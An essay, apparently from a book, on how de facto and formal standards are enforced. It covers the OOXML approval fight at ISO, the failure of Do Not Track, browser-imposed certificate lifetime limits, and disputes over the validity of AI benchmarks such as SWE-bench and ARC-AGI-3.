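Companies have no vote at ISO, but they can join the national committee that decides how their country votes. In Sweden, they could join by paying a membership fee. Committee members said the number of voters rose from 9 to 34 in two weeks, according to *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007). *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (BetaNews, 2007) counted 23 new members, some of whom had joined only the day before. The committee approved OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions.

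Three days later the Swedish Standards Institute annulled the result, citing evidence that one participant had voted more than once. The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007) reported that the merits of the format played no part. The institute had no time to vote again before the ISO deadline, so it said it would abstain. A Swedish yes would not have passed the draft, since 18 of the 70 votes, more than a quarter, would still have been against it.

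Microsoft's *Open XML*, a blog post by its standards director, admitted that an employee had e-mailed two partner firms, asking them to join and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the offer within hours, and Microsoft told the institute about it. The post maintained that the e-mail had not affected the vote. It also pointed out that IBM had been phoning many of the same firms to ask them to vote no, that Google had joined the Swedish committee late, and that Red Hat, a Linux company, had joined an American committee just to oppose the draft. The rules allowed late joining in every case.

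The number of countries that were participating members of JTC 1 also rose, from 30 when OOXML entered the fast track to 41 by the vote, according to Computerworld's *Critics*. Nine of the 11 new members voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Critics accused Microsoft of recruiting the new members.

But the newcomers did not decide either ballot. Without them, the draft would have lost more clearly in September 2007, with participating members split 8 to 14. Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, also counted 14 opponents among the original 30. In March 2008 the original members alone would have split 16 to 6, or 73 per cent in favour, and the draft would still have passed. The second test counts every country's vote, whether or not it is a participating member, so upgrading made no difference there. The newcomers' votes did widen the margin slightly in March, when the draft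 would still have passed if two supporters had switched to no, rather than only one. Venezuela, which critics had counted among Microsoft's recruits, later appealed against the result.

The new members did more damage to the committee's other work. SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee for document formats, had gained many members at the same time. Its ballots fail unless half the participating members respond. In October 2007, a ballot on an unrelated XML standard failed because 24 countries did not vote, although nobody opposed it. BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007) quotes the subcommittee's secretary warning that its work would "grind to a halt".

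Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer whose firm represented OASIS, blamed the 11 latest arrivals. In *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* (2007), he found that eight of them had not voted in a later ballot, and that seven of those eight had voted for OOXML. Rick Jelliffe, an XML specialist whom Microsoft had once offered to pay to correct Wikipedia's coverage of OOXML, replied below the article with a count of 21 countries that had joined SC 34 somewhat earlier. He could find no record of 11 of them voting on any other draft. Of those 11, five had voted for OOXML, five had voted against it, and one had abstained. Neither man was neutral, but Jelliffe's count is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Microsoft's side attracted members with a single interest.

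In Norway, the technical committee grew from about seven members to 30 and most still opposed OOXML, but the standards institute's administrators changed the country's vote to yes. Thirteen of the 23 remaining members resigned that October.

### Five days in Geneva, and four appeals

Ecma prepared 1,027 responses to the comments before the Geneva meeting. Five eight-hour days allow a little over two minutes for each. The delegates discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities, then voted on the rest using a form that let them approve, reject or abstain on each response. They had adopted this method by 29 votes to none, with 2 abstentions.

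South Africa counted 67 responses that the meeting had discussed. Brazil calculated that delegates had settled 838 responses, or 82 per cent of the total, by the default vote. Both countries appealed, as did India and Venezuela. South Africa complained that delegates had been made to write "a blank cheque" for Ecma's proposals, and that experts had spent the week working out better wording that the meeting never considered. Brazil said the chairman had cited lack of time in refusing to let it present a proposal on old binary files. India complained that it had not received the revised text and so could not judge whether to appeal against it.

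The heads of ISO and IEC recommended rejecting all four appeals. They said that the national bodies had accepted the voting method, and that any country with too little time to study the draft could have voted no. They agreed that nobody had distributed the final text but called this irrelevant, because countries were supposed to base their decisions on the original draft and the list of agreed changes. They also said that Brazil, an observer on JTC 1, technically had no right to appeal.

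These answers are mostly sound as readings of the rules but less convincing as a defence of the standard, since a country voting in March had to picture how hundreds of edits would fit together in 6,000 pages. South Africa complained more broadly that international organisations were using the fast track to get around consensus-building. The memo left that to the countries' judgement, "which they expressed through their positive or negative vote".

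An appeal needed two-thirds support on the organisations' management boards to go further. None got it, according to *ISO and IEC Members Give Go Ahead on ISO/IEC DIS 29500*, an ISO announcement reprinted by ThomasNet. *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (Updegrove, 2008) reports that the IEC board voted 8 to 4 to stop Brazil's appeal, the closest of the four votes, and 10 to 2 to stop India's. Britain had switched to supporting OOXML but wanted the board to hear all four appeals. Sweden voted against hearing any and asked for a review of the fast-track rules. ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008.

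### One standard or two

The best argument for OOXML was its compatibility with existing documents. Ecma and Microsoft said that it could represent everything in the huge stock of old Word and Excel files, which a format designed around another program could not. OOXML also defined a language for spreadsheet formulas. The first version of ODF did not, so two programs could both follow the ODF standard and still misread each other's formulas.

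To stay faithful to old files, Office Open XML had to keep their oddities. Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, an error copied from the earlier spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, and the Ecma text preserved the nonexistent 29 February so that date calculations in old files would still work. The draft also had a setting called autoSpaceLikeWord95, which told a program to space text as Word 95 had, without explaining how Word 95 did it. Critics said that only Microsoft could follow such an instruction. Ecma then agreed to supply the missing descriptions, which answered that objection but also suggested that the text had reached ISO too early.

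Ecma's second argument was that having two standards gave users a choice. It said that international standards often overlap and that the two formats served different needs. Microsoft accused IBM of using ODF's head start to keep a competitor out of government contracts, and IBM and Sun did both sell products based on ODF. But users mainly want to choose between programs, and a common format makes that easier. With two formats, every software maker has to write and test code for both, and files can lose information each time they are converted. A study by Germany's Fraunhofer Society found that many features of simple documents could be translated between the formats, but that others were complex or even impossible to translate. In a 2010 paper on the contest, Tineke Egyedi and Aad Koppenhol questioned whether competition between overlapping ISO standards leads to innovation.

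Opponents also doubted that anyone but Microsoft could ever implement all 6,000 pages. Mark Shuttleworth, founder of the Linux distribution Ubuntu, said his company would not invest in a standard so poorly defined. Supporters pointed out that Apple and Novell had sat on the Ecma committee, and Miguel de Icaza, a prominent free-software developer, called OOXML "a superb standard". Other programs now open most OOXML files well enough for ordinary work. But when their layout differs from Word's, people generally assume Word is right, so its behaviour still counts for more than the text ISO approved.

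### What people used, and what governments bought

Microsoft put Office 2007 on general sale in January 2007 with OOXML, in the form of .docx files, as Word's default, 14 months before the successful ballot and almost two years before ISO and IEC published the standard. People adopted .docx because they upgraded Office or received files from somebody who had. Massachusetts also accepted OOXML before ISO did, adding Ecma's version to its list of accepted formats in August 2007, a month before the first ISO ballot failed.

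The changes agreed in Geneva led to two variants of Office Open XML. "Transitional" kept the features needed for old documents, and "strict" left them out and was meant for new ones. Approval did not make Microsoft follow the strict version of its own standard. Office 2010 could read strict files but saved new documents as transitional, and Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, publicly criticised Microsoft for this. Office 2013 added strict as an option in the save menu, where few people would have had a reason to look for it, and kept transitional as the default.

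ODF's approval did not guarantee compatibility in practice either. Around 2008, Rajiv Shah and Jay Kesan of the University of Illinois tested how well different word processors handled the same documents and found imperfect compatibility in both formats. Microsoft added ODF to Office in 2009, but Excel dropped the formulas from many ODF spreadsheets made in other programs and kept only the last calculated values. Microsoft could correctly say that the standard did not define formulas.

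A government can also choose a standard as a customer, by writing it into contracts and instructions to staff. Britain did this in July 2014, when the Cabinet Office chose ODF for documents that officials share and edit, and PDF or HTML for those that people only read. Microsoft had lobbied for OOXML to be included. Britain's national standards body had voted for OOXML in 2008, but that did not oblige the government to use it. But the policy carried no penalties, and Office could by then save in ODF, so departments could comply without changing supplier. Many continued to publish Word and Excel files. Pressure from government buyers had led Microsoft to open its format to outside scrutiny and add support for ODF, but it had less effect on officials' habits.

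ISO approval therefore mattered mostly because it let governments with open-standards policies keep buying the software they already had. That was probably worth a great deal to Microsoft, but the approval did not determine which format people used.

The Swedish institute later required members to take part in a committee's work before they could vote. This would have stopped the last-minute arrivals of August 2007, including Google, but not a company that joined a year early. At JTC 1, a group reviewing the rules recommended running future fast-track meetings much like the one in Geneva, which dismayed Updegrove. Anyone with an interest could still join, and those with the most money at stake had the most reason to keep attending. When the group that maintains OOXML met in Copenhagen in June 2009, five of the 16 people there worked for Microsoft.

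## Do Not Track and web certificates: standards that cost the firms that follow them

It is harder to get firms to follow a standard that protects other people at the firms' expense than one they want themselves, as browser makers wanted a common HTML and Microsoft wanted ISO to approve its file format. Do Not Track was a signal people could send to ask websites not to track them across the web, and obeying it would have cost the advertising business money. Limits on the lifetime of web certificates make websites harder to impersonate, but they create work for the companies that issue certificates and for their customers. Both cases resemble the safety game, in which each firm does better by staying out whatever the others do. Most websites ignored Do Not Track, and W3C gave up on it in 2019. Certificate issuers voted down a shorter limit that year but were complying with it a year later.

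### What counts as tracking

A news site's pages usually load material from other companies, including advertising networks. A network can store a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, in a reader's browser and recognise the number when she later visits an online shoe shop that uses the same network. Over months, the network builds a record of what she reads and buys, which makes the advertising space it sells more valuable.

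In 2007 ten consumer groups called for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the American register of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013). The version that browsers adopted from late 2010 needed no list. If a user switched it on, her browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent, whether to the site she was visiting or to an advertising network. "DNT: 0" meant she allowed tracking, and the absence of the line meant she had not chosen.

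W3C set up a working group, which first met in September 2011. It had to write two documents, one defining the signal and the other explaining what a website should do on receiving it. Defining the signal was fairly easy. In February 2012 the major browser makers agreed at a White House event to build the signal in. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a group of American trade associations that runs the industry's own opt-out scheme, said it expected to add browser signals to that scheme within nine months.

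The second document raised the question of what counted as tracking. The US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, thought the signal should stop most collection of data about people's behaviour, as well as the targeted advertisements based on it, but advertisers wanted to keep collecting the data. At a meeting in February 2013, the group discussed storing shortened web addresses, so that a record would show that someone had visited a newspaper's site but not which story they had read. Members from the advertising industry replied that they needed the full addresses to detect fraud and to prove that they had delivered the advertisements a client paid for. One said they also needed them for up to seven years to satisfy accounting rules. The industry members said they would keep the full and shortened addresses in the same database, and consumer advocates doubted that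 much would change.

That summer the DAA proposed its own text. According to Perkins Coie's *An uncertain future for Do Not Track* (2013), it would have limited how long companies could keep specific addresses but let them continue collecting and using a person's presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". Someone who had switched on Do Not Track could therefore still have seen flight advertisements based on what they had read elsewhere. In July the group's two chairs rejected the text as the basis for further work. One of their criteria was that the standard should significantly change existing practice.

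The group eventually agreed on a definition. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across "multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A context is a set of pages and services under the same control. The news site could still record what people read there, but the advertising network could not connect those records with the shoe shop's. A company that openly owned both a search engine and a video site could combine the data from the two. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) lists exceptions that let even the network keep some data to limit how often a person sees the same advertisement, bill clients, protect security and fix faults.

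### The default and the walkout

On 31 May 2012, while the group was still arguing, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default on Windows 8. Microsoft's *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy* (2012) argued that people should make an informed choice to share their data, so privacy should be the default. It also conceded that nobody had agreed how a website should respond to the signal and that Microsoft's own advertising business did not yet respond to it.

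In June the working group reached a consensus against sending the signal by default. Singer and Roy Fielding of Adobe, an editor of the specification, later explained that the group thought websites would respect the signal only if they believed the user had deliberately chosen it. Fielding also wrote a patch for Apache, a popular web server, that for a time discarded the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10.

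Advertisers now had a good reason, or at least a good excuse, to ignore the signal. In October the DAA announced that its members did not have to honour signals set by browser makers, and that the bodies policing its code "will not sanction or penalize" anyone for ignoring them. Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings* calls such a signal "browser-manufacturer choice". This was partly fair, since people who clicked through the Windows setup screens had probably not been thinking about advertising. But they would not have been agreeing to tracking if the signal had been off by default, either. Most people leave settings alone, so the default would determine what happened to them. Websites also could not tell which Internet Explorer users had deliberately chosen the signal, so the default weakened it for those who had. Microsoft (2015) explained that it dropped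 the default in April 2015 to deny websites this argument. By then most websites were ignoring the signal from every browser.

The DAA left the working group on 17 September 2013. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), complained that after two years the group still had not defined "tracking" or the harm it was trying to prevent. He also accused Peter Swire, a law professor who had recently stepped down as co-chair, of throwing out W3C's procedures. Swire (2013) replied four hours later that the group had spent so many months on the DAA's proposals that consumer advocates had objected, and that the chairs had given about 40 pages of reasons for their decision. But he agreed that no workable standard would win active support from both sides.

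Jonathan Mayer of Stanford, who had co-written the original technical proposal, had already resigned, complaining that the group had no clear rules for making decisions. In a poll that autumn, 43 members responded and 66 did not. A small majority of those who responded wanted to continue in some form, but nearly half had no confidence in the process, according to *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* (2013).

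The group continued for five more years, until W3C closed it on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). The advertisers had no formal veto, and the chairs had overruled them on the text. But only websites and advertising networks could implement the text, much as only browser makers could implement XHTML 2.

### Why ignoring it was free

A server that received "DNT: 1" could send back the same page whether or not it obeyed. The browser could not see what the server stored, so neither it nor the reader could tell whether the server had complied. As Fielding and Singer put it, "The DNT signal alone does nothing to enhance a user's privacy."

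American law did not require websites to obey the Do Not Track signal. A 2013 California law made them disclose how they responded to it, but a site could comply by saying that it did not respond. Promising to obey was riskier, because the FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. W3C's rules would have required sites to explain why they disregarded the signal, but they applied only to sites that had adopted them. Twitter honoured Do Not Track for several years and stopped in 2017.

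### Global Privacy Control: a similar signal with a law behind it

In October 2020 a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control. Like Do Not Track, it adds a line to the browser's requests, in this case "Sec-GPC: 1". But this line means only that the user does not want the website to sell her personal information or share it for targeted advertising. The site may still collect data for its own use.

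The main difference is that some websites have to obey the signal. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, gave residents the right to opt out of the sale of their data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat a browser signal of this kind as a valid opt-out. The law covers only firms above certain thresholds, such as roughly $25 million in annual revenue, so many small sites can still ignore the signal.

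In 2021 the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, checked whether large retailers were honouring the signal. Sephora, a cosmetics chain, continued to send data from its website to advertising and analytics companies when the signal was switched on. It received analytics and advertising services in exchange, which the state counted as a sale even though nobody had paid cash. The law then gave firms 30 days to correct a violation, and the state alleged that Sephora had not done so. In August 2022 Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million and to honour the signal. The sum was small for a company of its size, but Bonta sent notices to other businesses the same day, and they now knew that his staff could test a website by loading it with the signal switched on.

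The dispute over defaults did not stop Global Privacy Control either. Brave, a browser people choose mainly for its privacy features, sends the signal by default. The final Do Not Track text would probably have allowed this too, because it made an exception where choosing a particular browser itself implies a preference.

### Why certificates expire

A web certificate is a file that links a domain name, such as a bank's web address, to a cryptographic key. When a browser connects to the bank, the site proves that it holds the matching secret key, and the browser checks that an issuer it trusts has signed the certificate. Before signing, the issuer verifies that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to put a particular file on the site. The certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain, so a dishonest shop can have a valid one. If a site has no valid certificate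 for its encrypted address, the browser shows a full-page warning and many visitors leave.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the certificate issuers that their software trusts. Issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body, and the browser makers include them in their conditions for getting onto the lists. The two groups vote separately, and a proposal needs two thirds of the issuers' votes, a majority of the browser makers' votes and at least one vote in favour from each group. Abstentions do not count. In July 2026, a proposal passed with the votes of 19 issuers and two browser makers, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026).

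A certificate records what was true when the issuer signed it. If someone sells a domain, the old certificate remains valid until it expires, and a seller who can divert visitors' traffic can use it to impersonate the new owner's site. If owners always buy certificates of the maximum length and sales happen at random points in a certificate's life, the seller would have a usable certificate for about 412 days on average under an 825-day limit, 199 days under a 398-day limit and 24 days under a 47-day limit.

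Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but browsers then have to find out. Checking with the issuer slows down the page, reveals to the issuer which site the user is visiting, and sometimes gets no reply. A browser can read an expiry date without contacting anyone. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage when an issuer makes a mistake and let the web abandon a weak cryptographic method sooner.

### From 825 days to 47

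In 2019 a certificate could last up to 825 days, and an issuer could reuse its check of the applicant for another 825, so a corrected check might take four and a half years to reach every site. Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting both periods to 398 days, about a year plus a month's grace. He moved the start from March to April 2020 because some customers avoided changing their computer systems until the end of February. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that the issuers still rejected the proposal.

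| Ballot | New maximum | Issuers: yes / no / abstain | Browser makers: yes / no / abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 / 0 | failed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by March 2029 | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 / 0 | passed |

Only 35 per cent of the issuers that took a side voted yes in 2019. With 31 such votes, the proposal needed 21.

In February 2020, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Apple announced that it would impose the limit itself. From 1 September, Safari would reject any new certificate valid for more than 398 days, and Apple might also remove the issuer from its devices' trusted lists, according to Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020). Most iPhone users would have been unable to reach a site with a longer certificate, so issuers had almost no buyers left for one. The issuer SSL.com planned to stop at 397 days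 to be safe, according to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and in July the Forum added it to its own rules through a ballot titled "Browser Alignment".

The next cut came more gradually. Google said in 2023 that it wanted a 90-day maximum and would seek it through the Forum or by changing its own conditions for issuers. Clint Wilson of Apple then proposed going to 47 days in stages, which Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed. The maximum fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). By then, issuers will be able to reuse a check of who controls a domain for only 10 days, so no certificate will rely on a check more than 57 days old.

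CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shows that no issuer voted against this proposal. Six issuers that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes, and three more abstained. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer and one of those three, warned that the drop from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. It feared that sites that couldn't automate renewals would abandon encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*.

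### Was it the penalty?

Apple could refuse a certificate that broke its rule, whereas nobody penalized websites for ignoring Do Not Track. That could explain the results, but so could other differences between the two standards.

Certificate lifetimes are much easier to define than tracking. Sleevi's proposal measured them from two dates inside the certificate and counted the limit in seconds. The issuers knew exactly what he was proposing in 2019 and still voted it down. The lack of a definition does not fully explain Do Not Track's failure. The working group had one well before the end, and its compliance rules spent almost three years as a candidate standard without attracting enough adopters. But the DAA had left by then, so we can't tell whether an agreed definition in 2012 would have kept the advertisers involved.

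Ease of checking probably matters more, because nobody can penalise a violation they can't detect. A browser reads a certificate's expiry date every time it connects, but it can't inspect an advertiser's database. The Forum's other rules suggest that the type of penalty matters too. Issuers must revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, yet Wilson's proposal acknowledged that this "does not consistently occur as expected", even where everyone knows which certificates are affected. Browser makers can punish a late issuer by removing it from their lists, and occasionally do, but that disrupts many customers who did nothing wrong. In June 2024, for example, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust after a series of compliance failures. Rejecting a single certificate because its validity period is too long causes much less disruption, and software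 can do it automatically.

Browser makers had some power over trackers. Internet Explorer 9 let users install lists of companies whose content it would block, and Safari and Firefox later restricted many trackers by default. But no major browser maker threatened to block companies for ignoring Do Not Track, and Google earned most of its revenue from advertising. Blocking would have been a crude penalty, since a browser could not tell which trackers were obeying the signal.

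The costs also differed. Do Not Track threatened the way many websites earned their money, whereas issuers could keep selling annual subscriptions and replace the certificates more often. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer whose certificates already lasted only 90 days, voted for the 2019 proposal to limit lifetimes to 398 days. As automatic renewal spread, more issuers could accept short lifetimes, which probably helps explain the 2025 vote. But issuers voted down the 398-day limit in September 2019 and were complying with it a year later. Their costs can't have changed much in that time, but Apple's announcement had changed what they could sell.

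Global Privacy Control, a signal very similar to Do Not Track, gained force once California could fine firms for ignoring it, which is further evidence that penalties matter. The comparison is imperfect because the law also supplied a clearer definition.

### Nobody could appeal against Apple

The Forum's two-thirds rule was meant to stop browser makers from imposing requirements that most issuers opposed. Apple broke no rule in 2020, because the Forum had never obliged browsers to accept every certificate that met its requirements. But Apple set a limit for practically every public website. Website owners had no vote on that limit and no independent appeal, and they have no vote in the Forum either.

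Even the published terms were incomplete. In May 2020 Adriano Santoni of Aruba, an Italian internet company, wrote to the Forum's mailing list that issuers understood Apple would treat an overlong certificate as a policy violation, but that nobody could infer this from its public announcement. His message, *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Santoni, 2020), asked Apple to publish the rule or explain why it would not. Issuers had good reason to want the rule in writing, because iPhones might stop trusting the certificates of any issuer that broke it.

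In Apple's defence, it gave about six months' notice, exempted existing certificates and chose a limit that all seven browser makers voting in 2019 had supported. The limit also protected people who had no seat in the Forum and could not be expected to inspect certificates. These are good arguments for this limit, but Apple could still impose a worse one, or one that mainly serves its own business. If TWCA is right about the 47-day limit, visitors to small sites could end up with less protection, and they could complain only to the browser maker.

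In 2024 the European Union adopted a regulation that limits browser makers' discretion by requiring browsers to recognise a class of website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. During the negotiations, Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers warned that the regulation could force browsers to keep trusting an issuer whose security had failed.

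## AI benchmarks: who decides whether a test still counts

AI developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores, which customers, investors and officials use to compare it with its rivals. OpenAI also relies on such scores when it decides whether a model is safe to release. No standards body approves these tests. A university group, a non-profit or a data company writes one, developers begin to report scores on it, and it becomes a de facto standard. Nobody can make a developer report its score on a particular benchmark or stop it from doing so, whereas Apple could enforce its limit on how long certificates stay valid by having Safari reject any that exceeded it. A benchmark counts for as long as enough developers and readers take its scores seriously.

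### How SWE-bench turns a bug into a test

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. One of these projects is Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django used to accept usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Someone reported the bug, and a contributor corrected the pattern that usernames had to match and added tests to confirm the fix.

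To turn this into a task, the researchers took a copy of Django from before the fix. The model receives the copy and the bug report and must change the code without seeing the tests. A program then runs the tests that failed before the fix, such as one that checks whether Django rejects the faulty username. It also runs tests that already passed, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

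Scoring takes little work because nobody has to read the model's code. But the contributors wrote their tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix that works just as well can fail. Some of the bug reports were also too vague for anyone to know what the tests would require. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most AI developers were soon reporting scores on that version.

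### OpenAI retires the test it had certified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of these tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

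Some tests were too strict. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. Other tests checked for work that the task description left out. A contributor to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs at once, and the task describes one of them but tests all three.

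The 59.4 per cent comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If no model could pass the 82 honestly, the highest possible honest score would be 83.6 per cent. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the bug report did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django.

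OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task to see what they had memorized. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the bug report and the fix for the username task when given only the task's ID. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word. GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix. OpenAI said earlier exposure to the tasks made models more likely to succeed, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

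OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and urged other developers to do the same, but it could not make them stop. Anthropic later reported 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have memorised parts of the answers or become good at guessing what the tests required.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs many benchmarks, had taken a milder view in an earlier analysis, calling the error rate in Verified "relatively low". Its current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed", though Epoch still has results on 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so earlier scores are hard to compare with later ones.

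OpenAI's audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. METR (2026), another non-profit that tests AI models, paid four people who maintain three of the original projects to review fixes by five models and the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected many of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Flawed tests can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, and OpenAI's 59.4 per cent mostly reflects tests that make models look worse.

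### Less than five months of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, had released in September 2025. Scale said its test would resist leaks into training data because it used public code whose licences discourage commercial reuse and other code bought from start-ups. It also said experts had added missing requirements to the task descriptions. Pro's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, explains that the center adopted Pro for its dashboard because developers were moving to it from SWE-bench Verified.

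The best score on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. This could be too low, since neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

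Some of the flaws were ones OpenAI had already found in Verified and Scale had tried to prevent, such as hidden tests that enforce requirements missing from the task description. Pro also had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have earned at least 10 of those percentage points on broken tasks.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI did not name a replacement but asked others to build new benchmarks, with tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

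### A competitor as auditor

OpenAI had an interest in both tests. When it advised its rivals to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, Anthropic held the record on Verified and OpenAI had just claimed the highest score on Pro. OpenAI did not need agreement from its rivals or from the people who had built SWE-bench, and neither group had a formal way to object.

Much of OpenAI's evidence holds up regardless of the company's motives. OpenAI named individual tasks, and anyone can check that the Pylint tests require a function the bug report does not mention. It also reported that its own model had seen some of the answers, and it retracted its advice within five months, which must have been uncomfortable.

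The choice of what to audit is harder to check from outside. A developer gains from finding tests that wrongly fail its models and has less reason to pay to look for tests that wrongly pass them. Few university groups could afford to do these audits themselves. The audit of Verified took at least 828 individual reviews by experienced engineers, and the audit of Pro took 1,430. A company with money at stake could afford the work, just as such companies could afford to send people to every meeting in the OOXML dispute. Its checking was useful to everyone, but it let the company decide which problems were found.

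### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, acts by pressing a key or clicking a cell, and has to work out the rules and the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation, a US non-profit, released the benchmark in March 2026. Anyone can play 25 of the games, but the foundation keeps the others private and uses 55 of them to test developers' models.

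ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and a model that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Anything that makes the model repeat itself therefore lowers its score sharply.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced that official scores would not use a harness. In early tests, one specially built harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that such a score mostly measured the ingenuity of whoever had built the harness. It wanted to measure how a model handles a new kind of problem that nobody has prepared it for.

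But some software still has to pass the game to the model and decide how much of the past the model can see. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected to the official software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI switched on two features it uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

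The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores are not comparable because Claude's came from the private games. Readers cannot adjust for the difference either, because the foundation's paper describes the private games as harder, while its current testing policy describes the public ones that way.

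François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He still ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different developers created "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory-management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

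| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two scores that most reports gave, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. With the same setting, the scores from the two harnesses differ by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so small differences within a column may be due to chance. All of these runs also cost more than the policy's $10,000 limit.

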